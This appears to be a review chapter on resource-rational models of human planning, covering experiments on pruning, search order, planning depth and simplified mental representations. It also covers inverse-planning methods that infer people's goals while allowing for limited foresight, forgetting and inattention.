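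To see why the order matters, suppose that the uncertain box now contains two envelopes, each holding 0 or 4 with equal chance, and that opening an envelope costs 0.2. The planner should open one. If it is empty, the box can't hold more than 4, so the planner should stop and take the certain 5. If it holds 4, the box is worth 6 on average, and opening the second envelope raises the expected result to 6.5, a gain larger than the 0.2 cost. This strategy opens 1.5 envelopes on average and yields 5.45 after costs, compared with 5 for no thinking. Its depth isn't fixed, because the planner goes further along a branch only if it starts well.

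The same reasoning can explain behaviour that looks like mere habit. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which people chose among three snacks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. People looked longer at the snacks they liked more. If each moment of looking gives a noisy estimate of how good a snack would be, this is a sensible use of time, because accurate estimates matter most for the snacks a person is likely to choose.

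### Giving up after a large loss

To prune a branch is to stop exploring it, as the planner in the envelope example did after finding the first envelope empty. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people prune only when it makes sense.

Forty-six volunteers learned to move between six boxes on a screen using two keys. Each move won or lost a fixed sum, and in each round they had two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. Most moves were worth −20, +20 or +140 pence, but a few brought a large loss of 140, 100 or 70 pence, depending on the participant's group. Participants in the 140 group could stop considering a route once it reached a large loss and still earn as much, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. In the other two groups, doing this reduced their earnings, most of all in the 70 group, because the best route sometimes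 led through the large loss to a gain of 140.

The researchers first tried a model that evaluates every sequence to the end. It favoured the move that participants actually made 77% of the time. In their pruning model, the planner may stop after any move and count everything beyond it as zero. On average, this gives

value of a move = its payoff + (1 − γ) · value of the best continuation,

where γ is the chance of stopping. It has one value after a large loss and another after any other move. With illustrative values of 0.6 and 0.2, a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 has a value of −70 + 0.4 · 140 = −14, although it really earns 70. Two gains of 20 have a value of 20 + 0.8 · 20 = 36, although they earn only 40. The planner prefers the worse route. Changing β doesn't correct this, because a higher β makes the planner follow its distorted values more faithfully.

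The best model combined pruning with a pull towards boxes that had usually led to high rewards, and it matched 91% of moves. The pull was needed to explain why participants sometimes accepted a loss that could no longer lead to a gain. From one box, they could lose 20 to get within reach of the large gain. When they had only one move left, they could not reach that gain, and the other key would have won them 20, but they still made the losing move about 40% of the time.

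In 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. Participants also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but including pruning improved the model even after the researchers allowed for this. Most importantly, the three groups pruned to a similar extent, although pruning considerably worsened one group's results and did not affect another's. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex. The 91% figure should be read with some caution because it describes the same choices the researchers used to fit the model, although they did penalise extra parameters. With 15 or 16 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a modest difference in pruning.

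People differ in how strongly they prune. Huys and colleagues found that healthy participants with more symptoms of low mood pruned more after large losses, which fitted their theory that serotonin is involved in pruning. The 2022 follow-up *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* took no neurochemical measurements, so it could not test that theory directly.

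These results are a problem for resource rationality, but they don't refute it. A rule such as "stop thinking about anything that starts with a big loss" takes little mental effort and may work well over a lifetime, even if it fails in this game. However, the experiment provides no evidence that the rule does work well over a lifetime.

### Choosing which steps to inspect

A person's choices reveal little about the thinking behind them. Most studies of planning nevertheless fit models to choices, according to the review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026). To observe the thinking more directly, psychologists devised a game in which players steered a cartoon spider through a web for three moves. Each junction hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, which players could reveal by clicking on the junction and waiting three seconds.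 There were only eight possible routes, but players could inspect the junctions in more than 2.7 billion different orders. Their clicks showed which future steps they considered, in what order, and when they decided they knew enough.

The researchers wrote the clicking as a metalevel MDP, with over four billion possible states of knowledge, and worked out the best strategy for different costs per click. They compared it with 48 models built from older ideas about planning. Each of these used one of three search orders:

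- Breadth-first search checks all the next steps before going deeper.
- Depth-first search follows one path to its end before trying another.
- Best-first search continues along whichever path looks most promising so far.

The models could also include rules for cutting the search short, such as satisficing, pruning or a limit on depth.

In the first experiment, 95 players earned an average of 0.92 points less per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random. The optimal strategy was the best predictor for 45 players, some form of best-first search for 41, and other models for the remaining nine. Best-first search is nearly optimal in a web like this one, which weakens the support for optimal planning. The players could have been using best-first search on any task, whether or not it was suitable.

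The second experiment separated these possibilities. In it, 298 new players chose among four paths, each five steps long, in settings that differed in where the extreme gains and losses could lie. The best strategy was to check the first steps when the extremes could lie only there, to click straight through to the end of a path when they could lie only on the last step, and to follow the most promising path when they could lie anywhere. The players changed their search in the same way. The optimal model predicted their clicks best in the first two settings, and best-first search with a simple stopping rule predicted them best in the third.

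In a third experiment, 291 players could click anywhere from the start. When the big values lay at the end of the web, players tended to begin there and work backwards. But when the order made no difference, they preferred to work forwards. Their clicks followed on from an already revealed junction 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the optimal strategy. The same preference appeared when 93 people played travel agents who looked up hotel prices to plan a cheap road trip. The optimal model predicted their searches best, but only after the researchers added a preference for working forwards. Without it, breadth-first search predicted them better.

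People therefore adapt what they think about to the task more than any single heuristic would allow, but not exactly as the optimal model predicts. It is less clear how this fits with the reflexive pruning that Huys and colleagues found, since players of the spider game readily clicked past small losses to find large gains. The values those players revealed stayed on the screen, while Huys's participants had to remember where each key would take them. Pruning may be harder to resist when looking past a loss means holding more in mind. Kuperwajs and colleagues list as an open question how a planner should search if its memory has a fixed capacity, instead of each computation carrying a penalty.

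### Looking further ahead with practice

A planning budget is the amount of search or computation a planner uses before acting, and depth is one measure of it. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) used puzzles that required one to eight steps of planning and found that people adjusted how far they looked ahead. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess* and *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation* have since looked for similar adjustments in chess and navigation. These studies don't explain why some people plan further ahead than others in the same task.

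van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied this with a game that few people had practised. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can search it exhaustively.

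Their model of a player first makes a quick estimate of how good a position is, based on patterns such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It then refines the estimate by best-first search, pruning moves that look poor. To account for human mistakes, the researchers added random noise to the estimates and made the model overlook some patterns on each move, as a person does when their attention lapses. When fitted to 40 people playing one another, the model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves left out of the fitting, far better than chance on a board with up to 36 empty squares. The researchers also compared it with 22 alternatives, including versions with one component removed, and found that search, pattern-based estimates and lapses of attention were all essential.

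Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. According to the model, they were looking about one move further ahead by the last session, which accounted for 36 of the 90 points. Another 46 came from overlooking fewer patterns. They became slightly worse at judging how much each pattern was worth. With practice, 1,000 users of a mobile app also looked further ahead and overlooked fewer patterns. These users did get better at judging patterns, but they had been worse at it to begin with.

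The finding that players look further ahead with practice is more certain than the estimates of how far they look. Those estimates put most players at four to six moves ahead, which is more than players report and more than earlier studies found. Noise builds up along each line of play in the model, so only the first few moves amount to a definite plan. The model also stops searching at random times, often long after its decision has settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave it a more sensible stopping rule, the estimated depths fell, but the increase with practice remained. An engineer could therefore conclude that practised players look further ahead, but not that anyone literally thinks five moves ahead.

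The researchers tested the measure by giving thirty players 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. The planning depth estimated by the model increased when players had more time, as it should if depth reflects the amount of computation. However, they did not play any better. According to the model, this was because they overlooked patterns more often at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra search. This is plausible, but the test would have been more convincing if extra depth had also led to better play.

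Psychologists have argued for decades about whether experts mainly search more or recognise more patterns, which complicates the interpretation of the four-in-a-row study. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) treats the study's results as a contribution to that debate from a relatively simple game. The two explanations may be compatible. Better players in the study also remembered the relevant patterns more accurately, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that faster recognition lets them evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search more deeply.

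Beginners may do little of this searching. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, from 2026, compares an "Expert Gamer", closely based on the four-in-a-row model, with an "Intuitive Gamer" that judges positions more simply and searches much less deeply. The Expert Gamer expands its search tree 636 times before each move, the average implied by van Opheusden and colleagues' data, and so looks about five moves ahead. For people thinking about a game they have just met, the results favour the Intuitive Gamer. This is compatible with van Opheusden and colleagues' results, which concern people after hours of practice. Together, the two sets of results show that a planning budget fitted to experienced players will not suit a beginner.

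### Planning over a simplified picture

Pruning and depth limits restrict how much of a plan people consider. People can also save effort before they start to plan by leaving things out of their mental model of the task. Someone crossing a room with a full tray might think about the table in their way but not the chair in the far corner.

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified picture a construal. They propose that people choose the one with the highest value of representation,

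VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

Here c is the set of things the person takes into account, and π_c is the best plan for a world that contains only those things. U(π_c) is how well this plan works in the real world, which includes the things the person ignored. C(c) is the mental effort of considering c, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of things in c.

With invented numbers for the tray, suppose that each step costs 1. Someone who ignores everything walks into the table, has to go around it and takes 12 steps. Someone who plans around the table needs eight, and taking the chair and a stool into account as well doesn't shorten the route:

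| Things taken into account | U(π_c) | C(c) | VOR(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Table | −8 | 1 | −9 |
| Table, chair and stool | −8 | 3 | −11 |

The best construal includes only the table. It is inaccurate, but only about things that make no difference to the plan.

To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles in a new arrangement. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the formula. This also held when the obstacles disappeared before the first move, so that participants had to plan the whole route in advance.

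Self-reported awareness is an indirect measure, and participants might simply have noticed whatever lay near their path. A second set of mazes, followed by a memory test, addressed both problems. Some obstacles lay far from the best route but mattered a great deal for choosing it, for example by closing off an alternative. After finishing a maze, 78 participants saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been there. They were more accurate and more confident about obstacles that the formula included. The researchers also put the formula and ten rival predictors, which covered visual cues and other theories of planning, into a statistical model. Removing the formula worsened the fit more than removing any of the rivals.

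Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the account does not explain how people find the best construal. Seven obstacles allow 128 different construals. Comparing them all would mean making 128 plans and checking how each would work in the full maze, which is much more effort than planning once with every obstacle included. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a method that requires less effort. The planner starts with a nearly empty mental picture and imagines moving through it. It looks where the imagined movement leads and adds any object it finds there to the picture before continuing. The picture only ever includes a small share of the objects, yet it still supports useful predictions. A person could plausibly carry out this procedure, although a planner that looks only where its imagined path leads could miss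 a better route elsewhere.

Construals give an observer another way to explain an inefficient action. A person who walks into the table may have left it out of their construal, even if they knew it was there and didn't want to go that way. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds this possibility into methods that infer what people want.

### Whether the costs can explain anything

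Someone who declines to look into the uncertain box may be irrational, or the time and effort of looking may outweigh its expected benefit of 1.5. Someone who does look must put that time and effort at less than 1.5. A modeller who can choose this value after seeing the behaviour can make both people, and almost anyone else, appear rational. Critics of resource rationality worry that all its successes may depend on such after-the-fact choices.

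Lieder and Griffiths' own procedure gives some grounds for the worry. The modeller describes the problem the mind has to solve, assumes a set of mental operations and their resource demands, derives the best strategy, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions to deal with any important mismatch. The last step is ordinary scientific practice, but it also lets a modeller keep adding resource demands until the mismatch disappears.

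In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) identified a related problem. Lieder and Griffiths present their approach as a method for generating models, but in places they seem to slip into claiming that people really are resource-rational. Their article says it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and their reply to critics (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) again describes the approach as an advance in method. This answers the objection only by giving up the stronger claim about people. Unlike a method, which can be unproductive but not false, that claim can be false, and it needs evidence from models whose costs could not be adjusted to fit each result.

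Such evidence exists, because a cost that explains one choice also limits what the person should do in others. If a person declines to look when the certain option is 5, and the cost of looking stays the same, they should also decline when it is 7, where looking is worth only 0.5. If they look when it is 7 but not when it is 5, no constant cost can make both choices optimal. The spider experiments used this kind of test. The researchers fitted the cost of a click to each player, but the prediction that a player would check first steps in one web and last steps in another came from where the gains and losses lay, not from the cost alone. Ho and colleagues went further by fixing the cost at one for each obstacle and registering their predictions in advance.

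*Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) varied the demands of a task instead of the effort that thinking required. Participants saw an array of coloured circles and had to pick the dominant colour. In the first of three experiments, the best-fitting model assumed that they kept only the most probable colour in mind. The second and third experiments made it harder to succeed without knowing how the colours were distributed. The best-fitting models assumed that participants kept the two most probable colours in mind in the second experiment and the whole distribution in the third. These later results suggest that participants in the first experiment could have retained more than one colour but had no reason to. The task involves perception, not planning, but it shows how to distinguish a limit on what people can do from a decision to save effort.

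The hypothesis has also failed some tests, which shows that it is falsifiable. Lieder and Griffiths themselves report that in simple perceptual decisions, such as judging which way most of a set of dots are moving, people gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy would justify. Players of the spider game paid too little attention to how far ahead the leading path was when they decided whether to stop. The researchers also had not predicted the players' preference for working forwards, and afterwards suggested that imagining events out of order might take extra effort. Critics object to this sort of repair, but the same preference then improved predictions in the road-trip task, with different people and materials, which would be unlikely if the repair were arbitrary.

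The objection remains strongest for pruning. If people prune even when it loses them money, a defender can always say that the reflex is worth having in ordinary life. To support that claim, someone would have to measure how often large losses in everyday decisions lead to larger gains, and show that stopping at a loss is a good rule given those frequencies. One rival explanation is the "plan-until-habit" model described by Kuperwajs and colleagues, in which the planner searches to a certain depth and then relies on remembered values for everything beyond it. This model reproduces several results from the pruning task, including the effects of time pressure and reward size. In this model, too, people trade accuracy against time, but they do it in a different way, so a good fit doesn't establish which limits actually shape their planning.

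A stricter test would estimate how strongly mental effort deters a person from thinking further in one task, then use that estimate to predict the same person's behaviour in another. The spider and road-trip experiments could not provide this test because each person took part in only one of them. The four-in-a-row study came closer. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated each player's parameters from complete games, then used them to predict which of two moves the player would prefer in difficult positions. The predictions were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Players also rated their chances of winning, and the predicted ratings correlated with the actual ones at 0.38. Both results are better than chance, but these tasks used the same board as the games from which the parameters were estimated.

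## Inferring goals from people who plan imperfectly

The softmax planner chooses each step with some random error, but people in the planning experiments mostly made mistakes because they gave up on a route after a large loss, looked only a few moves ahead, or left an obstacle out of their picture of the task. An observer who treats such a mistake as random can infer the wrong goal, because a sensible step towards a different goal will often seem a better explanation than a very unlikely slip.

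### A step into a dead end

A person with a floor plan reaches a fork in a building and wants to get to either A or B. The left corridor heads straight for B, but the plan shows that it ends at a locked door. Both corridors are equally good for reaching A. A planner who traces every route to its end would go left with probability 0.5 if they wanted A and 0.05 if they wanted B. The person goes left. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of B for this planner is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 0.09.

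Now suppose that 60% of people look only a short way along the floor plan, and that one of them who wanted B would go left with probability 0.9. The other 40% still plan in full. The chance that someone who wants B goes left becomes

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56.

| Assumption about people | Chance of going left if they want A | Chance of going left if they want B | Posterior for B |
|---|---|---|---|
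| Everyone plans in full | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 60% look only a short way ahead | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Lowering the rationality parameter β can't produce the second row. With two corridors, the softmax choice rule never makes the worse one more likely than the better one, so lowering β can raise the probability of going left for B to at most 0.5. It reaches 0.5 only when β is zero, and the model then treats every step as uniformly random, so no step can reveal a goal.

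Repeated observations make an observer who assumes random noise more certain of the wrong answer. If the same person goes left at three forks of this kind, this observer treats the three mistakes as independent, and the posterior for B falls to 0.001. If the observer instead assumes that some people are consistently short-sighted, the posterior rises to 0.78.

The observer also learns about the person's limitations. In the 60% version, a single step to the left raises the probability that the person is short-sighted from 0.60 to 0.79. The observer infers both the goal and the limitation from the same calculation, and most of the methods below use this in some way.

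This result depends heavily on the assumption that 60% of people are short-sighted. If only 5% were, B would get 0.16. Replacing random noise with a specific kind of mistake helps only if people make that mistake, and about as often as the model assumes. So it matters a good deal whether a method has been tested on real people or only on simulated ones that make exactly the mistakes it assumes.

### Temptation and false beliefs

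*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to build structured mistakes into the inference. It dealt with people who smoke every day and wish they didn't, rather than with search. A model that treats choices as roughly optimal could predict such a person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Hyperbolic discounting is a bias in which a reward d days away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so a person takes $100 today instead. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

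How people plan depends on whether they foresee temptation. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is "naive" because she planned as though her later self would share her present priorities. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated", so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

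If Alice knows the area, her walk is hard to explain except by temptation. She wasn't after a doughnut all along, because the same shop had a closer branch, and someone who simply preferred the café would have kept walking. Suppose, for illustration, that the doughnut is worth 10, k is 1 per step, and the shop is four steps from the start and the café six. At the start, the doughnut feels worth 10/5 = 2, so Alice heads for the café only if it is worth more than 14. One step from the shop, the doughnut feels worth 5, and with the café still three steps away, she gives in only if the café is worth less than 20. If temptation explains her walk, the café must therefore be worth between 14 and 20 to her, and Bayes' rule penalises explanations that work only for a narrow range of values.

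Evans and colleagues' program infers five things together: how much the person values each place, which places they believe are open, whether and in what way they discount, how steeply they discount, and how noisy their choices are. To test the program, they asked people to explain the same walks. One group of 120 participants knew that the walker was well informed and had seen earlier signs that the walker liked the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 participants without this background more often wrote that the walker didn't know about the nearer branch, wrongly thought that a noodle shop was open, or just liked one branch better. For each walk, the program and people ranked the same three explanations highest.

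In the last experiment, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker nonetheless preferred the café, and 27 of 50 participants (54%) agreed. This shows that many participants weren't just counting choices, since a count would favour the doughnuts, but the split is too close to even to show that people lean towards the café.

All these participants were observers who did not face the temptation themselves, so the results show that people explain behaviour by temptation and false belief, but not that the program recovers what a tempted person wants. Evans and colleagues list finding a benchmark other than human judgment as a priority. Their program also listed every combination of its unknowns, which is feasible only in a small grid.

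### Planners that stop early

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) addresses both short-sighted planning and the amount of computation that goal inference requires. Ordinary inverse planning needs a full plan for every goal before the first observation arrives. The observer can avoid computing these full plans if the person being observed never makes one.

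The limit here is the planning budget. The model person works as follows:

1. They draw a budget at random, which fixes how many positions they will examine before they stop. In the experiments the average was 38. Very short and very long searches are both rare.
2. They search outwards from where they are, using a noisy version of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* scores each position by f, the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the distance still to go, and examines the lowest score next. In the noisy version, the chance of examining a position is proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ sets the amount of noise.
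3. When the budget runs out, they settle on the position they selected last and walk there.
4. On arrival, or if something unexpected happens on the way, they draw a new budget and plan again.

All the randomness is in the planning. Once the person has a plan, they carry it out, so a bad plan produces a whole run of steps in the wrong direction, like the walk down the left-hand corridor. The search had little noise in the main experiments, where γ = 0.1 made a position one step worse about 22,000 times less likely to be examined. Most of the model person's mistakes must therefore come from the limited budget and the rough distance estimate, which ignored walls in the mazes.

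Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers a person's goal from their actions by keeping a collection of guesses, called particles, each made up of a possible goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the person moves, the algorithm calls the planner to extend only the plans that have run out. It then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation under its plan. The posterior probability of a goal is the share of the total weight on particles with that goal.

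Over time a few particles come to hold nearly all the weight. The algorithm then copies these and drops the rest. Because this can discard the right goal too early, an optional repair step either proposes a new goal near the person's current position or returns to the point where a particle's guess stopped matching the observations and replans from there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed the repair step for badly flawed paths, but left it out of their measurements of speed and accuracy because it is slow and hard to tune.

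The most informative test was a maze with three gems behind locked doors, in which each key works only once. In one path, the player uses their only key on the first door in front of the blue gem without fetching two other keys they needed, and can no longer reach any gem. By then, Sequential Inverse Plan Search had rated the blue gem the most likely goal, and it continued to do so. A softmax model favoured the red gem and then stopped updating its estimates, because it rates all actions as equally bad once none of them leads to a goal. A third method, which compares the length of the observed path with the shortest possible one, went back to rating the three gems as equally likely.

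Eight people judged the goals in ten such paths, six of them inefficient or failed. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the inferences of Sequential Inverse Plan Search and at 0.51 with those of the softmax model. In one path, the player takes a key that suggests the goal is the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key that only makes sense if the goal is the blue one. When the player turned back, both people and Sequential Inverse Plan Search switched to favoring blue. The softmax model still favored yellow, because its random action noise makes it fairly likely that a player will undo a step for no reason.

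The pilot study had only eight people, and the comparison between models wasn't entirely even. The softmax model discounted future rewards by 10% a step, which shrinks the advantage of a correct move when the goal is far away. This made nearby gems look more likely for reasons unrelated to planning, and it accounts for some of the misplaced confidence in red. A softmax planner with a fixed penalty for each step, like the one in the earlier grid example, wouldn't have this bias. But the softmax model also had an advantage, because the researchers specified in advance which positions the paths would visit. Without that information, its calculations failed to converge on this maze.

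The algorithm also inferred the goals of five people who played the games themselves, 30 paths each. Three quarters of the way along a path, its first choice was right 79% of the time for the gems (chance is 33%) and 73% of the time in a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words (chance is 20%). These are good results for a model whose settings were not tuned to the players, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not test a competing method on the same paths. The score for the gems was also almost the same as on paths from a perfect planner (80%), so the players may have made few mistakes for the model to explain. The results therefore show that assuming a limited planner does no great harm with real people, but not that it helps.

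The algorithm's advantage in speed is clearer. In the gem maze it took 0.86 seconds per step on average, while the softmax model without advance help took 154 seconds. The method based on path lengths was more accurate than the algorithm on efficient paths, where it identified the right gem every time, but it took up to 30 times as long across the whole set of tasks.

A limited planning budget explains only some human mistakes, and people also make other kinds, such as locking themselves out of their houses. Alanqary and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the approach to people who pursue the wrong goal out of confusion, plan badly for the right one, or make a mistake in carrying out a good plan. The tests, in two domains, again used people's judgments about someone else's behaviour, and the model explained their inferences about goals better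 than the alternatives did.

### Estimating how far a person looks ahead

Sequential Inverse Plan Search draws everyone's planning budget from the same distribution. An assistant would do better if it knew the budget of the person it is helping. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates both a person's budget and what they want from their behaviour.

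One argument against softmax noise compares a person's choices in two mazes. In the first, a small maze, the person can see both a blue star and an orange star and goes for the orange one. In the second, the best route to the orange star is just as short but harder to find, and the person goes for the blue one. The softmax rule has to give the same prediction for both mazes, because it bases the probability of an action on how good the action is and not on how hard that is to discover. A planner with limited computation finds the route to the orange star in the first maze and misses it in the second. An assistant that knew this could say "go right first" and leave the rest to the person.

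In the model, the chance of an action is an average over possible budgets:

P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b | person) · P(a | s, R, b),

where b is the number of steps for which the person runs their planning algorithm, R is the reward they are after, and P(b | person) is how often that person uses budget b. Fitting the model means finding the R and the budget distributions that make the observed actions most probable. This looks expensive, since the planner would seem to have to run once for every budget. The trick is to use "anytime" algorithms, which have a usable answer ready whenever they stop. A run of 100 steps passes through the answers for all the shorter budgets along the way, so it costs no more to consider all of them than to consider the largest.

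Jacob and colleagues tried the model on three tasks:

| What the model had to predict | Whose behaviour | Rival's accuracy | Accuracy with inferred budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move in a maze | Simulated agents | 20% | 44% |
| Colour a speaker meant (players grouped by skill) | People | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour a speaker meant (rounds grouped by difficulty) | People | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Next move in chess (players grouped by rating) | People | 43.77% | 44.17% |

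The maze result is the most impressive. It is also the least informative, because the five simulated agents planned with the same algorithm that the model assumed. The model recovered their budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps almost perfectly. The competing softmax model did not distinguish between the agents at all, and it scored below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four directions. The result shows that the calculation works when its assumptions are true.

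In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colour patches so that a listener picks it. A speaker who thinks about how the listener would take the word "purple" may call a purple patch "blue", because another patch is purple too. Each step of this reasoning about the other player uses one unit of budget. Over nearly 47,000 rounds of human play, budgets made no useful difference to the predictions. A model with no such reasoning scored 83.3%, in the middle of the other models' scores, since the listener can see all three patches and the literal meaning is usually enough. The budgets still looked sensible, as the weakest pairs of players came out as purely literal speakers and the stronger ones as a mixture. The softmax version didn't produce this pattern.

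For chess, the budget was the number of positions a player examines in a growing tree of possible continuations. The comparison model used the same search but, instead of softmax noise, varied how closely players stick to the first move that comes to mind. The gain of 0.4 percentage points amounts to about 48 of the 12,040 test moves. The inferred budgets are again more interesting than the predictions. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, which is consistent with the four-in-a-row experiments.

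In MIT News' *To build a better AI helper*, Jacob calls depth of planning "a really good proxy of how humans behave". The chess data support a weaker claim, that depth varies with skill and time as expected. Knowing a player's depth hardly improves predictions of their next move. Those predictions matter most for Jacob's suggestion that an assistant could step in when it detects that someone is about to make a mistake.

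More recent work accounts for how the same person looks further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) describes a model that learns one set of rewards and several ways of acting on them, each with a different planning depth. A separate component sets the mix of depths in each situation. Human participants did two road tasks in a simulator. On episodes held out from training, the model matched their behaviour more closely than a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The depths it inferred also correlated with independent psychological measures of the participants.

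Most of this work lacks that kind of outside check. But on the highway task, the estimates of how planning depth shifted agreed only weakly between repeated training runs on the same data (0.17 to 0.28). Allowing for limited foresight can evidently improve a model's predictions even when its estimates of that foresight are unreliable. Training also took at least four times as much computation as the standard method. As a next step, the paper proposes testing whether the inferred depth falls when the same person is put under time pressure.

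### People who forget

The woman in the kitchen planned well, but she had forgotten that there was a clean mug on the table. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people like her, who reason well from decayed memories.

Their task is a T-shaped maze. The walker has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, remember it, walk up the corridor and turn towards the arm that contains the same object. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ. The walker then works out what to believe from whatever memories are left and acts on that belief, with a little softmax noise. Because the walker has learned to live with its own forgetfulness, different values of θ lead to different habits:

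- With θ = 0 it takes one look and goes straight to the right arm.
- With θ = 0.4 it stays to collect several looks. A single memory survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or only 0.22, so it pays to have spares.
- With θ = 0.7 it sets off, forgets, and goes back to check.
- With θ = 1 it doesn't bother to look, and guesses.

In this model, the trip back to the room is evidence about θ. An observer who assumed perfect memory would see it as a mistake, and under softmax noise it would be a random one. The inference again uses particles, in two layers. The outer layer is a set of guesses about θ, and each of these has its own inner set of guesses about what the walker still remembers. After every move, the algorithm decays the memories, computes what a walker with those memories would have done, and reweights both layers.

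The algorithm needed few observations. By step 45, after a handful of trips through the maze, the average error in θ was 90% lower than after the first step, and by step 78 it was 95% lower. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the algorithm took some time to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because walkers with bad memories and those with somewhat worse ones often act the same way.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the estimate to a simulated assistant, which could stay silent, remind the walker of what it had seen for a small penalty, or tell it where to go for a larger one. The assistant learned to leave walkers with good memories alone and to offer moderately forgetful ones more reminders and directions. It mostly gave directions to those who would forget a reminder at once. It tended to speak up just before the turn, when a lapse would matter most.

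The study used only simulated walkers, and its setup made inference easier. The algorithm was given the maze and the rule by which memories decay, and it had to choose among only eleven values of θ, with the best behaviour for each worked out beforehand. Zhu and colleagues say that their rule is probably too simple for realistic agents. People also remember things wrongly, which the general framework allows for, but the version they tested could only erase memories. The walker also always wanted the matching arm, so the algorithm didn't have to infer its goal. The example of the woman in the kitchen is harder because an observer has to infer both that she wants the mug and that her memory has lapsed.

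### People who overlook things

A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not mind the risk, or may not have considered the ice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, by Banerjee and colleagues, starts from the finding that people plan over a simplified picture of a task, and also accounts for each person's habits of attention. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota will watch for ice by default, while someone from southern California may not.

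In the model, a driver picks a simplified picture c with probability proportional to

exp(VOR(c) + H(c)),

where VOR is the value of representation from the earlier account, and H adds a weight λ for every object of a certain type in the picture. A negative λ for ice means a tendency to leave ice out. The driver then follows the best plan for the world as pictured. The inference looks for the weights that make the observed driving most probable, adding up over all the pictures the driver might have had in mind.

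In a simple driving task on a grid, a car that crosses ice slips sideways with probability 0.4. The driver loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses a patch where slipping does little harm but steers around one near the parked cars. A driver with a strong tendency crosses both.

The usual alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, can explain the crossing only by changing what the driver wants. Banerjee and colleagues supplied the true rewards and let the method add a bonus for driving on ice, adjust the amount of noise and change how much the driver cares about the future. The simulated driver had crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the best-fitting reward model crossed one, mostly avoided the other, and sometimes never reached the goal. At least in this layout, liking ice predicts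 different behaviour from not noticing it. The researchers chose the layout to show that the predictions can differ, so the result doesn't show how often they do.

The method recovered the weights of 1,000 simulated drivers well for ice and cones but poorly for parked cars, because a bias in attention changes behaviour only when the stakes are low enough for the bias to outweigh them. To use invented numbers, if leaving a parked car out of their mental picture loses drivers 60 points on average, a driver with a λ of −50 for parked cars still has a net incentive of 10 to include the car and will nearly always do so. A driver with a λ of +50 will too, so the two drive the same way despite their very different habits of attention.

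One response is to choose situations in which the bias would show. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for environments in which a person's actions would reveal the most about the limits on their planning. This requires control over the environment, which an experimenter has but a self-driving car in traffic does not.

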